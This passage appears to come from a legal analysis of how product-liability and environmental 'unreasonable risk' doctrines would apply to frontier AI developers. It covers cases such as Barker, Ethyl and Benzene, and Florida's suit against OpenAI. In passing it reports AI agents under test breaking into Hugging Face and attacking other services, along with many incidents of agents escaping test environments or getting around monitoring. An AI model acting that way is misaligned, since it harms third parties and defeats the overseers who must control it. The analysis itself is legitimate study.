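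*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) narrowed the first test. Terri Soule's Camaro collided with another car, and its left front wheel broke free and crushed the floor of the car into her feet. She said the bracket holding the wheel was badly designed. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have let the jury decide this by asking what consumers expect. Ordinary drivers expect a car not to explode at a traffic light, but they don't know how a wheel bracket should perform in a particular kind of crash. When a case needs expert evidence on such a question, the jury must weigh the design's risks and benefits. Soule kept her $1.65 million because both sides had argued the case on risks and benefits anyway. The court also refused General Motors' request to move the burden of proof back to claimants.

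The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) instead puts the burden of proof on the claimant, who must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". It makes an exception for products so dangerous and of so little value that nobody should sell them in any form, but courts rarely apply this exception.

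| Test | What the claimant must prove | How the maker can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The maker did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | It took the precautions that a sensible maker would have taken |
| Consumer expectations | The product was less safe in foreseeable use than ordinary users expect, and this caused the harm | Ordinary users have no expectations on a point this technical |
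| Risk-benefit, under *Barker* | The design caused the harm | It must prove that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks |
| Third Restatement | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | The alternative was too expensive, didn't work or created other dangers |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the experts on each side are equally convincing about whether a safer design would have worked, the claimant wins under *Barker* but loses under the Third Restatement.

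States with frontier AI laws use different tests for whether a product is unreasonably dangerous. New York requires the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible, as its highest court held in *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983). Illinois uses both the consumer-expectations and risk-benefit tests, and treats a feasible alternative design as an important factor rather than a requirement. A claim over the same model could therefore be strong in California but doubtful in New York.

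### "Unreasonable risk" in safety statutes

Congress has put "unreasonable risk" into statutes too. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 lets a federal commission issue safety standards that are reasonably necessary to reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury". Manufacturers can challenge a standard in a federal appeals court, which checks whether substantial evidence supports it. In *Forester v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1977), a case about bicycles, the D.C. Circuit said that "unreasonable" calls for a balancing test like the one in tort law. The severity of the injury, adjusted for its likelihood, has to outweigh the harm the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers.

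The Fifth Circuit applied that balance in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978). Some people had gone headfirst down swimming-pool slides into shallow water and been paralysed. The Commission required warning signs on new slides and a chain across the ladder of large ones. It estimated the risk of paralysis at about 1 in 10 million, lower than an average person's risk of dying from a lightning strike. The court thought that even a risk this small could be unreasonable, because the injury was so severe, if a standard would reduce it without making slides much less useful or harder to buy. But the Commission had not tested whether the signs would change how people used slides, so the court set aside the sign and chain requirements.

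The Commission had better evidence about lawn mowers. It estimated that mower blades injured about 77,000 people a year, and it required the blade on a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds after the user let go of the controls. In *Southland Mower v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), the same court upheld that rule. It accepted injury estimates drawn from a sample of hospital emergency rooms and agreed that preventing the injuries justified some inconvenience and a higher price. But it rejected a requirement for shielding around the discharge chute, because the record showed hardly any foot injuries at the chute.

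*Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) involved a danger that was harder to observe. The Commission had banned a foam insulation that released formaldehyde gas into homes, partly because the gas might cause cancer. Its main evidence was a study in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing formaldehyde at levels far above those in most houses. From that result, the Commission used a mathematical model to estimate a risk of up to 51 cancers per million people. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban. It thought one experiment on 240 rats was too little evidence for such a precise estimate, and it faulted the data on household exposure because many of the homes belonged to people who had complained about the foam.

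A court hearing an AI case could treat laboratory tests of models in the same way. Suppose a state shows that a model helped volunteers plan a biological attack in a controlled experiment, and an expert uses the result to estimate the annual probability of mass deaths. The developer could cite *Gulf South* to object that the experiment left out most of the practical obstacles and that the estimate depends on assumptions. But the Fifth Circuit was reviewing a national ban that had to rest on substantial evidence. A jury deciding whether one company had been careless wouldn't need such an exact figure, and the experiment would still be evidence that the company knew about the danger.

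The government has done better under vehicle law. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required carmakers to notify owners of safety-related defects, and it defined safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and injuries. General Motors had fitted the same type of wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks in the early 1960s, and the government sued after some of the wheels broke. The company blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with heavy camper bodies.

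In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that a component is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. That includes failures caused by owner abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, but not those caused by ordinary ageing and wear. The government could prove its case from the failures alone, without finding the engineering cause, and the company then had to show that the owners' abuse was unforeseeable. Whether a number is "significant" depends on the failure rate, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. The court sent the case back for a trial because General Motors had produced enough evidence of severe overloading to dispute whether the abuse was foreseeable.

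The same court relied even more on severity two years later. The pitman arm, a part that connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, had been breaking on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. General Motors argued that the arms usually broke at low speed, often during parking, and had injured few people. The court found the risk unreasonable despite the small number of injuries so far, because a driver could suddenly lose all steering.

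### Whether software counts as a product

The design-defect tests apply only if a product caused the harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the Third Restatement's definition of a product, which begins with commercially distributed "tangible personal property." The definition also covers other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough, so it doesn't exclude software.

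Courts have long distinguished between an object and the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. A chatbot is hard to classify under this distinction because it is software that mostly produces information.

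The first important ruling on chatbots was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued by federal judge Anne Conway in Orlando in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of intense conversations with characters on the company's app. Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, a theory that matters to any developer whose model runs inside another company's app.

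The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so no appeals court will review the ruling. Other judges can follow it but don't have to. OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to take a different view in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argues ChatGPT isn't a product and that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot.

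The social-media addiction trials of 2026 suggest that claimants may not need to prove that a service is a product. In the California cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products for strict liability purposes, but she let the negligence claims continue. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

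K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most claims about what their users post. They also relied heavily on the companies' internal documents about young users. The jury therefore decided whether the companies had designed a digital service with reasonable care, which is close to what a jury would have to decide about an AI developer.

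A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer-protection law, in a case about child safety on its platforms. That sum is much larger mostly because New Mexico could seek a penalty for each of many thousands of violations. Both verdicts will affect how much companies are willing to pay to settle.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

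Florida has combined nearly all of these theories in one suit. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, makes ten claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They include negligence, gross negligence, failure to warn, defective design, and consumer-protection claims with penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

Florida argues its design claim under every test. It alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, because nobody expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. It also alleges that the dangers outweigh the benefits and that OpenAI could have used a safer design. The state has good reason to lead with consumer expectations, because in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, the Florida Supreme Court refused to adopt the Third Restatement's requirement that plaintiffs show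 an alternative design.

Florida describes the safer design only vaguely. One proposed alternative is ChatGPT without its "harm-causing features", which mostly restates the accusation. Another is that OpenAI could have listened to its own scientists, done more safety testing and kept its safety teams. Those points criticize how the company worked rather than describe a different product, and they fit the negligence claim much better. The state also cites Altman's warnings about human extinction in arguing that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. OpenAI can reply that those warnings were mostly about more powerful future systems, not the chatbot Floridians were using.

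Florida's strongest negligence allegations are probably those about what people inside OpenAI knew. The state alleges that the company ignored precautions its own scientists had urged, and that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. If Florida can prove these allegations, they may also support the gross-negligence claim, which requires something like conscious disregard for others' safety and could lead to punitive damages.

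The case has so far been about procedure. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that it raised a federal question because Florida relies partly on violations of a federal law on children's online privacy. Florida answered that it was using those violations only to support a claim under state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal court sent the case back in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction over the state consumer-protection claims and that federal law had not completely displaced them. A state judge in Highlands County will now handle the case.

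On 28 September the state asked that judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The original suit was about harm to ChatGPT's users, but the motion also relies on the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and an agent's access to an Australian health-statistics portal. The state argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company wants industry-wide policies (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

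A judge normally has to find that the state is likely to win before granting a temporary injunction, so a ruling on the pending motion could include the first written opinion on whether an AI developer failed to take reasonable care in testing its agents. But the state may struggle to justify an order about experimental agents that no consumer has used, because that order doesn't obviously follow from a claim that ChatGPT is a badly designed consumer product.

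### What carries over to frontier AI

The balancing approach should carry over almost completely to AI laws. State courts adopted it for defective designs, and federal courts read it into "unreasonable risk" in the product-safety statute. A court interpreting the same words in an AI law would need a strong reason to depart from it. A developer could defend a risky release by proving that the benefits were large and the remaining precautions were expensive or useless. It couldn't defend the release just by showing that a disaster was unlikely, since the court in *Aqua Slide* was willing to accept regulation of a 1 in 10 million risk if the precaution worked.

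Courts will also look for a **feasible alternative**. Even where the law doesn't require one, juries condemn a design much more readily after seeing a better one. In the Hugging Face case, the alternatives would be familiar security measures, such as disconnecting the test machines from the internet or having somebody watch the agents. OpenAI has since paused training on its most capable models until it has more safeguards, according to Walker and Lotz. Rules of evidence generally stop a claimant from using a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness, but they allow it as proof that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

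Internal warnings have often decided product cases. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a 13-year-old boy was badly burned when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and its fuel tank caught fire. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and engineers had identified fixes that cost a few dollars per car. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award. An AI developer whose staff have written that a test environment is leaking would face similar evidence.

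A company that investigates dangers carefully produces more documents for a claimant to use than one that never looks, which gives companies a reason not to investigate. SB 1047 addressed part of this problem by counting the rigour of an investigation in the developer's favour, and the surviving laws reduce it by requiring large developers to assess and disclose some risks anyway. Ignorance is only partial protection under ordinary negligence law, because the jury considers what the company should have known as well as what it knew.

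### Where the comparison breaks down

Product liability protects people from things that companies sell or distribute. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and hadn't released them, so the design-defect tests probably don't apply to that event, however dangerous the design was. Hugging Face would have to sue under another theory, such as negligence. The same problem would arise in any disaster that begins inside a developer's own systems.

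Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the possibility that negligence would be inadequate if an agent can escape despite every sensible precaution. For a few activities that stay highly dangerous even when people do them carefully, such as blasting with explosives, the common law holds whoever carries them out liable for the harm regardless of fault. Courts have kept that category small and would be unlikely to add a break-in that damages only data. The court wouldn't need the category if it accepted California's account of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI missed obvious signs of trouble.

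Mukherjee and Chang go further, arguing that an AI system's autonomy shields the people behind it from liability because tort law is designed for either a tool that somebody controls or a person who can be sued. That seems overstated for developers. A negligence claim is about the developer's own decisions, including what it tested, what it connected to the internet and whom it assigned to monitor the system. California has also barred the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

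Harm to strangers is harder to handle, mainly when a criminal causes it. Section 402A covered users and consumers, and the Institute took no position on bystanders. California extended the protection to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a car with a failed drive shaft swerved into oncoming traffic. Makers must also plan for foreseeable misuse, as General Motors had to with overloaded trucks, but courts are much more reluctant to hold a maker liable when someone deliberately uses its product to kill. OpenAI is relying on that reluctance in the Florida State University cases. Consumer expectations don't help much either, because the victim of a biological attack never used the model.

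An **alternative design** is also hard to prove for a frontier model. An expert can fit a different bracket to a Camaro and crash it, but few claimants could afford to train a second model to show it would have been safer and just as useful. They might point to a competitor's model with similar abilities and better safeguards, much as Hand pointed to the one towing line that supplied radios. If no competitor had such a model, that would seriously weaken the claim in New York, but less so in California, where the developer would have to justify its design.

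A claimant could try to avoid the problem by calling the model's behaviour a manufacturing defect, but this argument is probably wrong. A maker is strictly liable when an item departs from its intended design, and the claimant doesn't have to show an alternative design. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, so a model that breaks into another company's computers has arguably departed from it. But a manufacturing defect is normally a flaw in one item that the others don't share, such as a crack in one bottle. Every copy of a model has the same weights, and courts usually treat a flaw common to the whole line as a design defect.

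The vehicle cases depended on counting failures, and how well that works for AI depends on the size of the harm. Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, such as agents escaping test environments or getting around monitoring. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real harm. A court following the wheels case would want to know how many times agents had run without trouble, and how other developers' agents compared. It could then decide whether the number of incidents was significant, even if no one had explained why the models behave as they do.

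No such count exists for mass deaths caused by AI. The pitman-arm decision helps the government somewhat, because the court acted on the severity of the danger even though few people had been hurt. But the arms had broken, and everybody understood what happens when a moving car loses its steering. With a model that might help somebody make a weapon, a court would have to predict both that the safeguards will fail and that a disaster will follow.

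## How much risk environmental law has treated as unreasonable

Environmental law has dealt with predictions of harm since the 1970s. A person who breathes in a carcinogen today may not fall ill for decades, so a regulator that waits for proof of harm will usually be too late to prevent it. Congress therefore let officials act against some pollutants that "endanger" health and against chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk". Judges have read "endanger" to cover a small chance of grave harm, but they have been less consistent about "unreasonable risk". The Supreme Court also required a workplace regulator to show that a risk was "significant" before acting on it.

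### Fibres in the water and lead in the air

The Reserve Mining Company processed taconite, a low-grade iron ore, on the shore of Lake Superior and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock into the lake every day. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and people in Duluth and other towns drank the water. Doctors knew that inhaling asbestos caused cancer in workers, but they didn't know whether swallowing it was dangerous. In April 1974 a federal trial judge ordered the company to stop the dumping at once, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1974).

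In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit applied a statute that allowed courts to stop water pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The court conceded that harm was not more likely than not and that nobody could forecast a rise in cancer rates. It still upheld the injunction, because "endangering" covers potential harm and the court thought this threat grave enough to require a remedy. But it gave the company a reasonable time to move its dumping onto land. The danger was neither "imminent" nor "certain", as Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* explains, and the plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore.

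A year later, the D.C. Circuit stated the same idea almost as a formula in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Refiners had been adding lead to gasoline since 1923, and by the 1970s cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Makers of the additives argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm.

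The court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Something can endanger people without harming them, as when a hurricane threatens a town and then misses it. Danger also has no fixed probability threshold, because it consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". A small risk of a great harm or a great risk of a smaller harm can therefore count as danger. In the terms of Hand's formula, "endanger" covers the probability (P) and severity (L) of harm but not the burden of precautions (B).

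The *Ethyl* court limited this in a footnote. It cited with approval an earlier decision that had let the Atomic Energy Commission give very little attention to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so improbable. So even a catastrophe can be too unlikely to count as a danger, though the court didn't say how unlikely.

The additive makers also argued that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous by itself. The court answered with the example of a person whose blood contains 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but together they would be a definite threat to health. If each source had to be dangerous on its own, the EPA could hardly ever regulate any of them. AI developers make a similar argument when they compare a model's help with that of textbooks and rival models. *Ethyl* would give only limited help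 to a state that wanted to consider the combined danger, because the test in the surviving AI laws is whether the developer's own model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

Another part of the opinion would be harder for a state to use. The D.C. Circuit declined to require step-by-step proof where a precautionary statute protects health, the evidence is at the frontier of science and an expert administrator has made the decision. It still ruled out "hunches or wild guesses". An attorney general suing an AI developer is not an expert administrator, so a court would have less reason to accept that official's view of uncertain evidence. *Reserve Mining* is closer to such a suit in that respect, because the governments there had to persuade a trial judge who heard the witnesses himself.

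The two predictions turned out differently. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, studies of Duluth's population failed to confirm that the water was a serious threat to people who drank it. Lead proved more harmful than the EPA had thought. American health officials now follow up children with 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, whereas the *Ethyl* opinion puts the first symptoms of poisoning at 50 to 60 micrograms in nearly the same amount of blood. Together, these outcomes show that a precautionary rule can be too strict or too lenient, but they don't show whether the judges were right to act on what they knew.

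### Benzene and the demand for a significant risk

Benzene, a solvent and component of gasoline, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of harm at much higher levels but very little at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require about $266 million of investment in equipment.

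The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980. ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) describes the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best", though enough to support the old limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side), held that a workplace can be "safe" without being risk-free, so OSHA first had to find that existing conditions posed a significant risk. According to the Court's own summary, the agency had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented such a risk.

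Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens didn't say where between them a risk becomes significant. He added that OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

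To meet this burden of proof, OSHA had to show that the risk was probably large enough to matter, not that any worker would probably die. A risk of one in a thousand could be large enough. The additive makers in *Ethyl* had asked for a much heavier burden, which was proof that harm itself was probable.

The two decisions are therefore closer than lawyers sometimes suggest. The EPA had also found a "significant risk" from lead, and it had reviewed studies of lead in ordinary city dwellers. OSHA lost because it relied on a general policy about carcinogens and did not establish how dangerous 10 parts per million was. The four dissenting justices objected that nobody could calculate the risk at that level, so the plurality was making workers bear the risk of scientific uncertainty.

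OSHA issued the same limit again in 1987, this time estimating that exposure at 10 parts per million over a 45-year working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. That rule is still in force. But the requirement can also justify a decision not to regulate. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice describes how the Secretary of Labor declined in 1985 to limit dust in cottonseed-oil mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active and unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health, but the Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would reduce.

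The *Benzene* case interpreted a workplace law, and only three justices, including Stevens, joined his whole opinion. It still shaped environmental practice because the EPA regulates many of the same chemicals and often faces challenges from the same industries. After the decision, a rule with no estimate of the risk looked easy to challenge in court. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit relied on the case when it told the EPA to decide what level of vinyl chloride emissions was "safe", and said that "safe" need not mean risk-free. Numerical risk assessment became routine at the agency, including under statutes that did not require it.

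### The price of a life in the asbestos case

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the EPA restrict or ban a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency used the Act to ban nearly all asbestos products in stages. Nobody disputed that asbestos kills people, but manufacturers argued that the remaining uses caused too few deaths to justify the expense of a ban.

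They largely won in the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court applied the balancing test from the consumer-product cases, including its own decision on swimming-pool slides. It then set out what the EPA's own estimates implied:

| Product banned | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Asbestos shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
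| Asbestos coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Asbestos paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

The judges remarked that toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over the same 13 years as the bans on pipe, shingles and coatings would save. They did not name an acceptable price. Reason's *The Price of Life* reports that economists separately estimated the ban's cost at $49 million per life saved. It also reports research finding that workers accept dangerous jobs for about $5 million in extra wages per expected death.

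Although brakes accounted for most of the lives that the EPA expected to save, the court found that the agency had not properly considered whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would have more accidents. The court also held that the EPA could use benefits it had not quantified to settle a close case, but not to outweigh a large gap between costs and measured benefits. The statute also required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with the risk, but the agency had compared its ban mainly with doing nothing.

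A developer accused of creating an unreasonable risk could cite the ruling to ask what a safeguard costs for each life it is likely to save, and whether delaying a model would lead to deaths that its medical uses could have prevented. It could also object if the state described the danger as too great to quantify. But the ruling is less useful to a developer that ignored a cheap precaution, because the court objected to expensive bans with small benefits.

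Rothschild (2024) writes that after this ruling the EPA never again tried to use the act to ban a chemical already on the market. Officials, environmental groups and members of Congress argued for decades about whether to blame the statute or the agency's poor analysis. Both explanations are plausible, since Congress wrote the "least burdensome" requirement and the EPA relied on weak evidence about brakes.

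Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it finds such a risk, it must regulate the chemical, and it considers costs only when choosing how to regulate it. Congress also removed the requirement that the agency choose the "least burdensome" regulation. In 2024 the agency used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos in the United States.

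The change shows that a legislature can exclude cost from "unreasonable risk" by saying so. Neither SB 1047 nor New York's first RAISE text excluded it, so a court interpreting either would have had good reason to count the cost of precautions, as the Fifth Circuit did.

### A judge assesses fluoride

What makes a risk unreasonable is less obvious once cost is excluded. The fullest answer from a court came in a case about fluoride, which many American towns add to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. In 2016, campaigners asked the EPA to regulate the practice because it might harm children's brains. The agency refused, and the campaigners sued. Under the amended act, the court decides such a case afresh, without deferring to the agency.

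In *Food & Water Watch, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Edward Chen looked for the dose at which fluoride becomes hazardous and compared it with the dose people receive. The plaintiffs had to show that the two doses were too close together for safety, but they didn't have to prove that ordinary tap water lowers IQ.

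Chen made the comparison in two ways. In one pooled analysis, each additional 0.28 milligrams of fluoride per litre of a pregnant woman's urine was associated with a loss of one IQ point in her child. The median for pregnant American women was 0.8 milligrams, so many were already above the hazardous level. In case that analysis was wrong, he also used a much higher hazardous level of 4 milligrams per litre of drinking water, at which there was little dispute about the association. The EPA normally requires exposure to be no more than a tenth of the hazardous level, because some people are more sensitive than others. A tenth of 4 milligrams is 0.4, which is below the 0.7 that American towns aim for.

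Chen then decided whether the risk was unreasonable by considering how serious the harm was, how many people it affected, how vulnerable they were, and how often and how long they were exposed. Losing even one or two IQ points can reduce a person's education and earnings. More than two million pregnant women and babies were exposed, whereas the EPA had acted on other chemicals when 500 or fewer people were exposed. He therefore ordered the agency to respond, but let it choose the measure, from a warning label to a ban. He stressed that he had not found with certainty that fluoridated water is harmful.

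His second calculation depends heavily on the margin of ten. The National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, had reviewed 72 studies of people and drew its conclusion only for levels of 1.5 milligrams per litre and above, about twice the level in tap water. Toxicologists have used margins like this for decades, so a judge can adopt an established one. AI has no accepted equivalent, so if a model scores 40% on a test of weapons knowledge, there is no agreed way to tell whether that is far below a dangerous score or just below one.

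The American Dental Association objected that Chen gave too little weight to evidence that fluoride prevents oral disease, according to ADA News' *US Court of Appeals overturns lower court order in EPA fluoride case* (2026). The objection is partly to the statute, which excludes "nonrisk factors" from this decision. But more tooth decay is itself a health risk, so it isn't clear that Congress meant to exclude it.

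The Ninth Circuit vacated the ruling on 21 May 2026. In its decision, attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the court faulted Chen for taking over the case. After a first trial in 2020, he had declined to rule, waited for new research that the parties had agreed not to use, and later held a second trial. The appeals court told him to decide the case using only the record of the first trial. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams is an unreasonable risk. E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* adds that the decision sets no precedent and that Chen can no longer use the Program's final report, which supplied much of his evidence. In August the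 plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to give them until 19 October to seek its review.

Chen's method may still influence other judges, but his order has no legal force. The appeal is also a warning for AI cases, where the science can change between the complaint and the trial. If both sides want a ruling based on this year's tests, a federal judge may have to give one, even if the judge thinks next year's tests will be much better.

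### The repeal of the greenhouse-gas finding

Courts still rely on *Ethyl* to interpret "endanger", and a current case could test that reading. Section 202 of the Clean Air Act covers vehicle emissions that contribute to air pollution which endangers public health or welfare. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases meet this standard. Industry groups complained that the agency had not said how much risk or harm was enough. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA*. The court quoted *Ethyl* and held that the agency didn't need to set a minimum and could judge probability and severity together.

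On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded that finding and repealed the vehicle standards that depended on it. Six days later, seventeen health and environmental groups filed a challenge in the D.C. Circuit (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). The court had issued no final decision by early December.

The litigation over repealing the endangerment finding has so far dealt with procedure. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) describes an order of 22 April that set deadlines for motions but none for the main arguments. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, thinks the judges are stalling, though such an order is weak evidence of that. In a motion of 29 July, which Menton quotes, the challengers themselves, including about 20 states and many cities and environmental groups, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They say that the EPA called regulating vehicle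 emissions "futile" and changed its analysis of that point after the public had commented on it.

A ruling on futility would interest AI developers, who often say that holding back one model achieves little when competitors will release similar ones. The Supreme Court rejected a related argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), observing that agencies usually deal with large problems one step at a time. But the D.C. Circuit could decide the new case on whether section 202 covers global pollution at all, and might then not address how probable a harm has to be.

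Courts continue to uphold precautionary decisions. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's listing of two "forever chemicals" as hazardous substances, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules*. The statute covers substances that "may present substantial danger", a phrase no more precise than "endanger".

### A 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths

Suppose a frontier model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Both numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of 10 deaths a year. If the victims are a random selection of 340 million Americans, there are several correct ways to describe the same risk:

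| Description | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster in one year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of the disaster within 75 years | About 1 in 130 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 |
| One person's chance of dying from it in one year | 1 in 34 million |
| One person's chance of dying from it in 75 years | About 1 in 450,000 |

Under *Ethyl*, a court would probably call this a danger. The harm is far worse than the harm from leaded gasoline in that case, so a much smaller probability would be enough. The developer's best argument would rest on the footnote about reactor accidents. That argument would be hard to win if the court accepted the figure of 1 in 10,000 a year, because a disaster with a 1 in 130 chance of happening within a lifetime is hard to dismiss as remote.

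The answer under *Benzene* is less certain. Stevens's examples concern one person's odds of dying, which here are about 1 in 450,000 over a lifetime. That is roughly 2,200 times his example of a trivial risk and 1/450 of his example of a significant one. It is also within the range, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, in which the EPA commonly treats lifetime cancer risk as a matter for judgement. The developer would emphasise the individual odds. The state would answer that Stevens was discussing deaths that happen one at a time, and that killing 100,000 people at once would also wreck hospitals, businesses and public order. The state has the better argument, but *Benzene* does not require a court to accept it.

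Cost matters if the clause says "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk". If each life is valued at $10 million, a round figure in the range that federal agencies use, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth up to $50 million a year. One that eliminates the risk for $1 billion a year would cost $100 million per life saved, near the top of the range for asbestos shingles in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*.

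These results all depend on the assumed 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss falls to one death every hundred years, and the billion-dollar safeguard costs $100 billion per life saved. Lawyers would argue much more about the probability than about the severity, because everybody agrees that 100,000 deaths would be a catastrophe.

An expert might estimate the probability by multiplying the chances of four steps: that a capable group tries in a given year to make a weapon with the model's help, that the safeguards fail, that the model's help makes the difference, and that the attack then works. If the expert estimates each chance at 1 in 10, the product is 1 in 10,000. If the true chance at each step is a third of the estimate, the product falls to 1 in 810,000. Laboratory tests can provide evidence about the safeguards and the model's help. They provide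 almost none about how many groups will try, and the developer would criticize that estimate the way the Fifth Circuit criticized the cancer estimate drawn from 240 rats.

The burden of proof can change the result even when experts report their uncertainty honestly. A judge might think there is a 40% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and a 60% chance that it is 1 in 10 million. The average risk is about 1 in 2,500, or 40 expected deaths a year, which is a serious danger under *Ethyl*'s reasoning. Under *Benzene*, however, the government must show that the risk is more likely than not to be significant. If the judge considers 1 in 10 million trivial, the government loses, because that is the more likely figure.

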